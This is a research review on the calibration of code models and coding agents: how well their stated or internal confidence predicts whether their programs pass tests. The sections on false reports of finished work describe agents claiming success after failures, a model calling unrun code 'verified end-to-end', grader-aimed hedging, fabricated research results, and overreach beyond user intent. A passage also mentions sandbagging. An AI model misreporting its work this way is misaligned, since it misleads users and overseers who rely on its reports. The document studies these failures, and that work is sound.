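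Seventeen signals were computed for each program. Some combine its token probabilities, others measure how much up to ten programs for the same task differ, and two have a language model judge the code. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the best signal varied by model and benchmark, and its AUROC was always between 0.60 and 0.70. The two language-model judges had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63.

Six more signals used only the prompt, before the model had written any code. Most performed close to chance, but one reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, slightly better than any signal based on the finished program. For that model and benchmark, the signals may have reflected the difficulty of the task more than the correctness of the code.

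None of the 17 signals involves running the programs. He and colleagues ran their programs and compared the outputs, which gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84. They used different models and tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that what programs do is more informative than how probable their text is.

Rathnasuriya and Yang left BigCodeBench out of the AUROC test because some models passed too few of its tasks. They did compare average token probabilities there:

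| Model | Pass rate | Average, passing programs | Average, failing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 6.5% | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 20.6% | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 23.8% | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.2% | 0.897 | 0.920 |

CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder gave higher confidence to programs that failed than to programs that passed. None of the 114 programs in each model's top 10% by confidence passed, while a random selection of the same size would have included about seven passing programs for CodeLlama and nine for Qwen2.5-Coder. None of the programs in CodeLlama's top 25% passed either.

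The study doesn't explain this reversal. One possible cause is answers that copy the prompt or repeat themselves, because each token in them is easy to predict. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rates also suggest something odd about its answers. It did nearly as well as OpenCoder on HumanEval+ (71.3% against 78.0%) but passed only about a third as many BigCodeBench tasks. If unusable answers are the cause, a simple check for runnable code would remove many of the confident failures.

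Selecting by confidence worked better on MBPP+, at least for some models. CodeLlama passed 46.0% of all tasks but 65.8% of the tenth where its average token probability was highest. That tenth had only 38 programs, of which 25 passed, so the true figure could be quite different. OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four models, passed 71.2% of all tasks but only 67.4% of the quarter where its confidence was highest.

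Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made two of the models more confident in wrong programs. For OpenCoder's failures on MBPP+, the average token probability rose from 0.869 to 0.922, with no clear change in how well the model's confidence separated correct programs from wrong ones (AUROC). DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failures, but its AUROC improved slightly, from 0.44 to 0.57.

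Generating more programs didn't remove the problem either. After 50 attempts at each MBPP+ task, CodeLlama still hadn't solved about 90 of them, and the other models hadn't solved roughly 45 to 57.

The most hopeful result comes from Rathnasuriya and Yang, who calculated how many independent directions a model's internal activity used while it processed a program. In two models on HumanEval+, the activity used more directions for failing programs than for passing ones in many of the middle and later layers. This may be a sign of errors that token probabilities miss, but longer programs can also raise the number of directions, and the study doesn't report how well the measure identifies individual failing programs.

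### A better Brier score with no more skill

Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried recalibration. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of the average token probability from 0.459 to 0.248, but the skill score afterwards was only about 0.001.

This is bucket collapse, and it happened because CodeLlama's confidence hardly varied. It averaged 0.925 for programs that passed and 0.919 for those that failed. Suppose it had been exactly 0.92 for every program. With 46% of the programs passing, the Brier score would be

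0.46 × (1 − 0.92)² + 0.54 × 0.92² = 0.003 + 0.457 = 0.460

which is almost exactly the measured 0.459. Now replace every 0.92 with the pass rate:

0.46 × (1 − 0.46)² + 0.54 × 0.46² = 0.134 + 0.114 = 0.248

After Platt scaling, the Brier score is about 0.25, the same as the skill score's reference of 0.46 × 0.54. The whole improvement came from learning that CodeLlama passes 46% of such tasks. In Murphy's terms, the rescaling removed a reliability penalty of (0.92 − 0.46)², or about 0.21, and the original confidences had almost no resolution.

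On BigCodeBench, the same correction lowered CodeLlama's Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061. The corrected score is far lower than 0.248 only because nearly all the programs failed, and the skill score was again about 0.001.

### Evidence from stronger models

Token probabilities from small open models are weak evidence of how the percentages stated by the best current systems behave. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model stated its probability of solving each BigCodeBench task before trying it, and attempted the task separately.

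Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily and AUROC tended to rise as capability increased. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning because a reasoning model could solve the whole task before giving its estimate. This ensured that the estimates came before any solution, but many people use these models with reasoning on. An estimate made in advance also can't account for a mistake in the finished code, such as a missing line to sort a list.

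Moran and Whiting asked whether such estimates are specific to the model that makes them. They had 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predict yes or no whether they would solve problems from six benchmarks, one of which involves writing scientific code. When one model expected to solve a problem and another didn't, the first did better on it hardly more often than chance, after allowing for some models being better overall. A Claude model's predictions matched a Gemini model's results about as well as they matched the Claude model's own. If this holds for code in general, a high estimate mostly means that the task looks easy for language models.

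Some newer models can state useful probabilities on tests that don't involve code. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports results for 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy and Brier figures can be converted into approximate skill scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had 67% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.191, which gives a skill score of about 0.13. The skill score was about 0.22 for Opus 4.5 and about 0.44 for Opus 4.6, which had 76% accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a recent model, did poorly, with an ECE of 0.344 and a clearly negative skill score.

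Good results on one test may not carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) studied question answering by AI agents. When the evidence was easy to find, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, which implies about two mistakes, but it made 21. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence over a wider range.

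The closest evidence on how well the newest models judge finished programs is Farrag's review experiment, in which six models accepted hardly any buggy programs. This suggests that a current model could often find its own mistakes if asked to check. But Farrag's models reviewed code with known bugs and gave verdicts rather than probabilities. A model that misread the task while writing a program may also misread it the same way while checking. No published study yet seems to have compared the newest models' stated percentages for their own short programs with those programs' test results.

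### Overconfidence in rare languages

In 1999 the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported that people who did worst on a test tended to overestimate themselves the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models for the same pattern, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B, across 37 programming languages. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice questions about programming. The models answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 1.

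The weaker models were more overconfident. Individual models were also more overconfident in languages where they did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, their confidence was closer to their performance or below it.

Much of this overconfidence in rare languages could arise because a model's confidence stays the same when the questions get harder, as GPT-3.5's seems to have done in tests by Spiess and colleagues. The model needn't be especially bad at judging its own code in those languages.

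The study's correlations are hard to reconcile with its main claim. Besides asking models for a confidence number, the researchers had them choose which of two questions they were more confident about, and converted the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. They then subtracted this relative confidence from the stated confidence and called the difference overestimation. It had a rank correlation of 0.775 with actual performance, so it was greater where models did better, which is the opposite of a Dunning-Kruger effect. The ratings also run from 0 for the lowest question to 1 for the highest, so they aren't probabilities of being right. The charts of stated confidence against actual performance are better evidence than the correlations.

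*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* includes a smaller test with generated code in eight languages, but it relies on the same kind of correlation (0.734). Campos and colleagues provide more direct support, finding that Qwen3-Coder's confidence was much further off in Rust than in Python, although they used token probabilities instead of probabilities the model stated. A programmer working in an uncommon language has good reason to discount a confident answer.

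### Whether models act on their confidence

Someone who is only 60% sure of an answer should decline to give it if the penalty for a mistake is high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models do this. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, with the penalty stated in the prompt. With a penalty of λ, answering scores at least as well as declining on average only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). That is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for 10, and 99% for 100.

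The models kept answering almost every question despite the penalty, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%. With penalties of 10 or more, its decisions about whether to answer agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

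Wang and colleagues then applied the rule to the models' stated confidences, declining each question where the confidence was below the threshold. All ten models they report on scored better this way than with their own decisions, but their scores were still negative, whereas declining every question would have scored zero. The stated confidences on these questions were so inflated that applying the rule to them correctly still lost points.

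The study used science and maths questions. Barkan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on code and reached a more favourable conclusion. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve BigCodeBench tasks, with a one-dollar reward for success and a one-dollar fine for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half, and showed it the result of every contract it accepted. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they stated.

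Two differences probably explain the disagreement. The stakes in the contracts never changed, so a model that accepted every task above some fixed level of confidence would look rational there even if it would not adjust to a rising penalty. Barkan and colleagues also estimated how risk-averse each model was from its choices, whereas Wang and colleagues used the points without adjusting for risk. Allowing for risk aversion makes it easier to count a decision as rational.

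The contracts also show that a model's willingness to attempt a task can change while its stated confidence barely does. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, the right proportion, but its stated chance of success had fallen only a little and was still too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit. Evaluators who recorded only the stated percentages would have missed most of the difference between these models.

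Telling small models to decline when they are unsure isn't enough to make them do so. Rathnasuriya and Yang told their models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", which would carry no penalty. One task was to check whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder submitted a program that checks for a sum of two squares instead, so it gives the wrong answer for 3, which is 4 − 1. Rathnasuriya and Yang report that the other models behaved similarly, but they give no refusal rates.

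### Calibration inside code editors

Code editors could use confidence to decide which suggestions to show or highlight. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues tested this in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (2025), which was presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. Their data, recorded from real use, cover 24.8 million suggestions in Java, Python and Kotlin from Mellum-4b, a small model from the software company JetBrains, on about 760,000 devices.

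The predicted event was whether the developer accepted the suggestion, which happened 26% of the time. Acceptance is not the same as correctness, since developers can accept code with a bug they haven't noticed or reject working code because they wanted something else.

Koohestani and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Platt scaling cut its expected calibration error from 0.301 to 0.092 and raised the skill score from −0.558 to −0.015, but the rescaled confidence was still no better than always predicting the average acceptance rate. Fitting a separate curve for each programming language made no consistent difference.

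This was a hard test because Koohestani and colleagues fitted the curves to different data, about 20,000 examples in which success meant writing something similar to the original code, and then used the curves to predict acceptance. The records also include only suggestions the editor displayed. If the editor had already hidden the least confident ones, the rest would have been harder to tell apart.

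Updating the curve for each developer, using what they had accepted before, raised the average skill to 0.020. It was 0.024 for the most active developers and 0.009 for the least active. Results varied widely between developers, with a standard deviation of 0.107. A separate curve for each developer on each project did slightly worse overall, and did worse than the general curve where data was limited.

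The study also asked developers how an editor should show confidence, and they preferred colours to numbers. Of 148 who chose between two designs, 76 wanted highlighted lines in a panel of generated code, 55 wanted a coloured mark beside automatic completions, and 17 wanted neither. The typical rating for usefulness was only 3 out of 5. In interviews, five developers said a score alone wouldn't help them decide whether to accept code, and asked for reasons instead. A note such as "unsorted lists untested" would give them a reason.

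## Confidence of coding agents in their own work

A coding agent may read dozens of files, edit several and run the software many times before it submits a change. Its confidence estimate should predict whether the whole task will succeed, which usually means whether the submitted change passes the hidden tests. Confidence in each step isn't enough to predict this. If a task needed 20 steps and each had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 20 would be right only 54% of the time. But an agent can also notice and undo a mistake, in which case multiplying the step probabilities underestimates its chance of success.

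Evaluators can ask for the estimate at any point. Before the work, a team could use it to decide whether to give the agent the task. During the work, they could use it to decide when to stop a failing run or call in a person, and afterwards, to decide which changes a person needs to review.

Later estimates should be better, because the agent has seen more of the code, error messages and test results. Tests that the agent wrote itself are weaker evidence, since they can rest on the same misunderstanding as the code. For example, an agent that wrote the neighbours program and tested it only on sorted lists would see every test pass.

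### One hundred tasks, four ways of asking

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. These are substantial tasks, with changes averaging 107 lines across about four files, and a run could take 15 minutes. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success, in one of four settings:

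- Before the work, it saw the task description and could read the project's files.
- During the work, it saw the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it saw the description and the finished patch (the set of changes to the code), and could browse the changed project.
- In the last setting it had the same information as after the work, but the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

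The estimating agents couldn't run any code, which kept them from seeing test results. These are the results for three of the settings, with 95% intervals for AUROC where Kaddour and colleagues give them:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
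| Average estimate, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC, looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models were badly overconfident in all three settings. Their Brier scores convert into skill scores between −0.32 and −3.5, much worse than always predicting the overall success rate. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and settings, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

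The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. Only one of the seven AUROC intervals in the table lies wholly above 0.5. For all three models, estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary estimates made after it, even though the later ones drew on more information. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. The agreement across models is suggestive, but it would happen fairly often by chance, especially since all three attempted the same tasks.

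Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option in Chromium, the browser's underlying software. After seeing a tidy patch, the model gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed. This example fits the explanation, but the study didn't test it directly.

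Favouritism towards a model's own code doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave higher estimates for GPT's patches than for Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

### Losing confidence midway

Estimates made during the work fell as the run went on:

| Average estimate | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Finished patch | Tasks solved |
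|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell on 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. Throughout, the confidence levels for successful and failed runs stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points on successful runs and 38 on failed ones. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful runs about as often as failed ones.

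A better ECE can be misleading here. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 at the first checkpoint to 0.19 at the last because its average confidence fell towards its 35% success rate, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but this may be chance, because Gemini solved only 22 tasks.

The estimates jump at the end, especially for Claude, whose average rose from 17% to 61%. Midway, the model reads a record full of unfinished work and dead ends, with a prompt that mentions signs of confusion, whereas afterwards it reads a clean patch. This difference in what the model reads may explain more of the change than any difference in the chance of success.

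### Asking for bugs

Telling the model to look for bugs lowered its estimates. In a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, a one-line patch that added an identifier to a list of fields failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after following the code further and finding that a later function would still leave the field out.

Across all tasks, the share of failed patches that received an estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of an assessment from $0.23 to $0.52.

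For GPT, the bug prompt lowered estimates by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, so it did not help separate the two. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the low ECE probably arose mostly because scaling pushed the estimates into just a few buckets.

The prompt may have helped the other two models more. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so it would take a larger study to confirm that asking these models for bugs helps them find any.

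The bug prompt also reduced misleading agreement between the models. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. A shared prediction of success from three companies' models is therefore weak evidence that they will succeed.

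### How much broken tasks could explain

All of these figures depend on the benchmark's tests being correct, but OpenAI's later audit judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken. Some of the confident estimates may therefore have been right and the tests wrong. Neither study calculated how much this could matter, though their figures together give a rough limit.

Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were broken, and the tests rejected a working patch on each one. GPT's true success rate would then be 65% instead of 35%, and the gap between its estimate and its success rate would shrink from 38 points to 8. Claude's gap would shrink from 34 points to 4, and Gemini's from 55 to 25.

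This limit is very loose. It would be reached only if each agent had solved all 30 broken tasks, although GPT would have passed only half of the other 70, and Claude and Gemini fewer. Some broken tasks also have lenient tests that let wrong patches pass, which hides overconfidence. Later models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so at least a third of the broken tasks must accept some patch.

A less extreme assumption is that the tests rejected every solution to the broken tasks, but each agent actually solved those tasks at the same rate as the sound ones. True success rates would then be 50% for GPT, 39% for Claude and 31% for Gemini, and the agents would be overconfident by 23, 22 and 46 points. Even this assumes more false rejections than the audit supports, so most of the overconfidence is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

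The tests are a less likely explanation for the weak discrimination. If GPT's confidence were unrelated to whether a task was broken, its AUROC after the work would rise from 0.58 to about 0.60 under the less extreme assumption and to 0.65 under the extreme one.

### Asking the agent itself after every step

Barkan and colleagues found that all the models they tested overestimated their chance of success before starting short tasks. They also followed agents through 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, and estimated its chance of success after every call. After submitting its answer, the agent reflected on it and gave a final estimate.

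All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and later fell below its starting value. The models quickly became confident on tasks they would go on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. Their confidence then slowly rose on the other tasks too, and the separation shrank. Confidence estimates may therefore be more useful for stopping failing runs if they are requested fairly early.

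These results conflict with those of Kaddour and colleagues, where Claude's confidence fell during the work. The difference may come from which agent made the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which might have taken each completed step as progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had another agent review the record. The two studies also used different Claude models and benchmarks, so this explanation is only a guess.

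The studies also disagree about whether hindsight improves confidence estimates. Four of Barkan and colleagues' ten models, all four from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after the first step, and several Sonnet models improved noticeably when they reflected on a submitted answer. An agent that has done the work has a record of which commands failed and which tests it ran, whereas a reviewer given only the patch has to infer this from reading it. So the finding that less information gives better estimates may apply only to reviewers who can't run the code.

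Better estimates would also have drawbacks. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can alert the target, so an agent that can predict which steps it would fail is more useful to an attacker. Overconfidence also makes it harder for a model to hide its ability by deliberately aiming for a lower score, because it would fail some questions by accident as well as the ones it failed on purpose, and would score well below what it intended.

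### When code that runs looks like success

Agents also give a simpler estimate without being asked, when they report that a task is done. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, April 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 business scenarios. The agents wrote and ran code to work on a fictional company's records in Odoo, a program for managing sales, stock and staff. In one scenario, two customers ordered office chairs with different deadlines and budgets, and the agent had to achieve a profit margin of at least 25%. A checking program then compared the final database with the required result.

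With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios. On harder ones it broke rules and missed cheaper solutions, but it "almost always reported success", whatever the result. Ivanov and colleagues don't say exactly how often it reported success.

In one case, the rule was to order only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the vendors' names. The code ran without an error but could select the wrong companies. In another case, the policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive. The agent scheduled separate days and reported success.

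Ivanov and colleagues attribute the agents' overconfidence to the feedback they receive. A misspelled field name causes an error message, but an order from the wrong country doesn't, so the agent fixes the reported errors and concludes that the job is done. They think training may strengthen this habit, because passing tests and running without errors usually do mean success in ordinary programming tasks. The experiment didn't test this explanation, which could be done by adding warnings about broken rules and seeing whether the agents became less confident. The explanation does fit the failures they describe, in which the agent assumed its code was correct because it ran.

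### False reports of finished work

An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded is overconfident, but one that reports success after seeing a test fail is misrepresenting its work. AI labs have begun to measure this misrepresentation in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a test of honesty in summaries. The model receives the record of a coding session, presented as its own work. The record contains clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or a missing feature. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes with encouragement such as "Looks like you did a great job!" The summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failures.

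Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article about the card, lists the rates of dishonest summaries as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 51.9% for Opus 4.6, 6.0% for Mythos 5, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose sessions in which an earlier model had misled the user, so the high rates don't describe ordinary use. The sessions were also shorter than those in which such failures usually occur. The improvement between models is more informative than any single rate.

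Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives much lower numbers. It shows how often a model's final report in training contradicted what the model had done. On tasks that all the models shared, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

Opus 4.6 scores 51.9% on one measure and 0.59% on the other. The first covers only failed sessions that gave the model an incentive to hide the failure, and it counts a mere omission as hiding it. The second covers all training episodes, including successful ones, and uses an automatic classifier that flags only clear contradictions. Newer models do better on both measures, but neither gives the share of "finished" reports that are wrong, which is the number a user would want.

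Honest reporting prevents only those false reports of success that hide a failure the agent noticed. In an invented example, an agent fails 20 tasks out of 100, doesn't notice 10 of the failures, and hides 5% of the 10 it does notice. On average it reports success 90.5 times, and 10.5 of those reports are wrong, but only 0.5 come from hiding a known failure. Making this agent perfectly honest would barely change how often its reports are right.

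A coding agent can confidently report the result of a check that it hasn't fully carried out. Digital Applied describes a case from Anthropic's use of a near-final version of Mythos 5. The model rebuilt a company's revenue workflow, checked the code without running it, and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow straight away and it failed. In another case, the model reported that errors hadn't changed after a software release, but it had looked at only one type of error while 77,000 of another type accumulated. In both cases, a reader could have caught the problem by asking which commands the model ran.

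Cautious wording doesn't always reflect real doubt. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic found internal signs that the model expected a grader in about 24% of training episodes for coding tasks that were especially easy to cheat on. When researchers suppressed this signal, the model hedged less about minor decisions, but its code stayed essentially the same, so some of the hedging may have been aimed at the grader. The signs appeared in only about 3% of cases in real use, so the effect there is probably smaller. In July, Anthropic also reported the opposite problem, a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

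Other companies' models have similar faults. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI listed making up research results among its examples of GPT-5.6's misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The company advises users to supervise the model's work, particularly on long tasks.

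### Reading success from internal states

If what an agent writes about its success is unreliable, the numbers inside the model might be a better guide. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026) tested this with three small open models, two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and one of DeepSeek-Coder. The models had up to ten turns per task, and the tasks were 200 in Bash (a language for typed computer commands), 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 short Python exercises.

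The main method, the Action Representation Probe, records the activity in the model's final layer after the agent writes each command and before the command runs. Each record is a list of thousands of numbers. The method averages these lists over the run, excluding the final command to submit, and compresses the average to 64 numbers. A simple statistical model, fitted to runs with known results, converts those 64 numbers into a probability of success. A second method measures how much the internal activity changes from step to step.

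Mammen and colleagues compared both with two methods that use only token probabilities. One takes the average token probability and rescales it. The other, from earlier work, uses 48 features of how the token probabilities change during the run. Every method made its predictions for runs that it hadn't learned from. The table gives the range over the nine combinations of model and task type, with skill scores calculated from the published Brier scores:

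| Method | AUROC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.45 to 0.70 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Changes in token probability | 0.58 to 0.80 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Movement of internal activity | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.00 to 0.22 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.04 to 0.31 |

The probe outperformed both token-based methods in eight of the nine combinations. The measure of movement did worse than the 48 features in four of them. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python, the average token probability had an almost perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.002, but its AUROC was only 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

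The probe's scores are much better than those of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues asked for an estimate, but the comparison is unfair because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled runs on the same kind of task, while the agents got no examples. Mammen and colleagues didn't ask their own models for an estimate, so their experiment doesn't show that reading internal states works better than asking the model directly. The probe may also have learned to recognise easy tasks. Its inventors propose using it to stop an agent before a harmful command, but they scored it only on whole runs.

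Reading internal states also requires access to the model, which companies rarely give to outsiders. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) argues that most users of commercial models can only practically measure confidence by asking the model for it, because generating many answers at every step is too slow and expensive. Matsnev suggests asking the agent for two numbers, its confidence in its next action and its doubt about whether the request is complete.

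In simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, this helped agents recognise when to ask a question. On the household tasks, a score combining the share of vague requests an agent caught with the share of its questions that were justified was 73% higher on average than when agents were asked for one confidence number. The study didn't include coding tasks, but the distinction matters there too. An agent that doubts its code can run more tests, but if its instructions leave out a required function name, it can find out only by asking.

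## Weighting confident errors against hedged ones

A hedged error is a wrong program that a model delivers with low stated confidence or a warning, and a confident error is one that it presents as almost certain to work. A reader who sees "55% sure" will probably test the code before relying on it, but one who sees "95% sure" may not, so the confident error is likely to do more damage. Scoring rules differ in how much more they penalize it.

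The table compares three scoring rules. Pass/fail grading gives a penalty of 1 for every failure, regardless of p, the model's stated confidence that the program passes. The Brier score is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Log loss is −ln p for a program that passes and −ln(1 − p) for one that fails.

| Program | Pass/fail | Brier | Log loss |
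|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, stated at 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Wrong, stated at 0.55 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Right, stated at 0.95 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Right, stated at 0.55 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Pass/fail grading penalizes two wrong programs equally, even if the model was 95% confident in one and 55% confident in the other. The Brier score penalizes the confident error about three times as much as the hedged one, and log loss penalizes it almost four times as much. Both scores also penalize a correct program more at 55% confidence than at 95%. Otherwise, a model could lower its average penalty by hedging about everything.

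The two rules differ most near certainty. A wrong program given 0.999 confidence has a Brier score of 0.998, only slightly more than at 0.95, but its log loss is 6.91. At a confidence of 1 the log loss is infinite, so a single such failure would make a model's average infinite however well it did on the other tasks. Evaluators who use log loss usually cap the stated probabilities, for example at 0.99, and the cap then determines how much that failure counts.

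### Rules that favour an honest number

Suppose a model believes that its program has a probability q of passing, and it states p. Its expected Brier cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is lowest when p = q, so any other p gives a higher penalty on average. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. For a model that is 60% sure, the expected penalty is 0.24 if it states 0.6 and 0.3625 if it states 0.95.

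Log loss is also proper. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and the derivative with respect to p, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q.

Using the absolute difference between p and the outcome, instead of the squared difference, destroys this property. If a model is 60% sure, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for stating 0.6, but only 0.40 for stating 1. Stating 1 gives the lowest expected penalty whenever the true probability is above one half.

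### Payments that reward exaggeration

Wen and colleagues, who found that training could make wrong programs more convincing, paid their human raters under an improper scoring rule. The raters chose 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% as their confidence that a program was correct. A correct decision earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence. A wrong decision earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75% confidence. An answer of 50% earned $2.

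A rater who thinks a program has a 60% chance of being correct can expect these payments:

- Claiming 100%: 0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1 = $5.80
- Claiming 75%: 0.6 × $4 + 0.4 × $2 = $3.20
- Claiming 50%: $2.00

Even a rater with no idea would expect $5 from claiming certainty one way or the other, and only $2 from admitting the doubt.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this payment scheme isn't a proper scoring rule. They wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against treating the confidence labels as true probabilities. Their approval results are safer because they depend only on whether a rater leaned towards "correct" or "incorrect", and the payments still favoured the answer the rater thought more likely.

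A proper rule would have had a drawback of its own, because raters could have earned most of the maximum payment without reading any code. Suppose each rater had earned $9 × (1 − squared error) per program. Someone who is 60% sure would then expect $6.75 from answering 50%, $6.64 from 75% and $5.40 from 100%. The best answer is 50%, the closest of the five options to the rater's real belief. But a rater could also collect $6.75 per program by answering 50% every time.

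### Why guessing pays under pass/fail grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who guess in exams in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a guess can only help. Its expected score is its probability of being right, which is above 0 for at least one possible answer.

A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that declines to answer when it is unsure. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests end up favouring the guesser. Kalai and colleagues think this helps explain why confident falsehoods survive the later stages of training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same work, adds that such falsehoods aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when uncertain.

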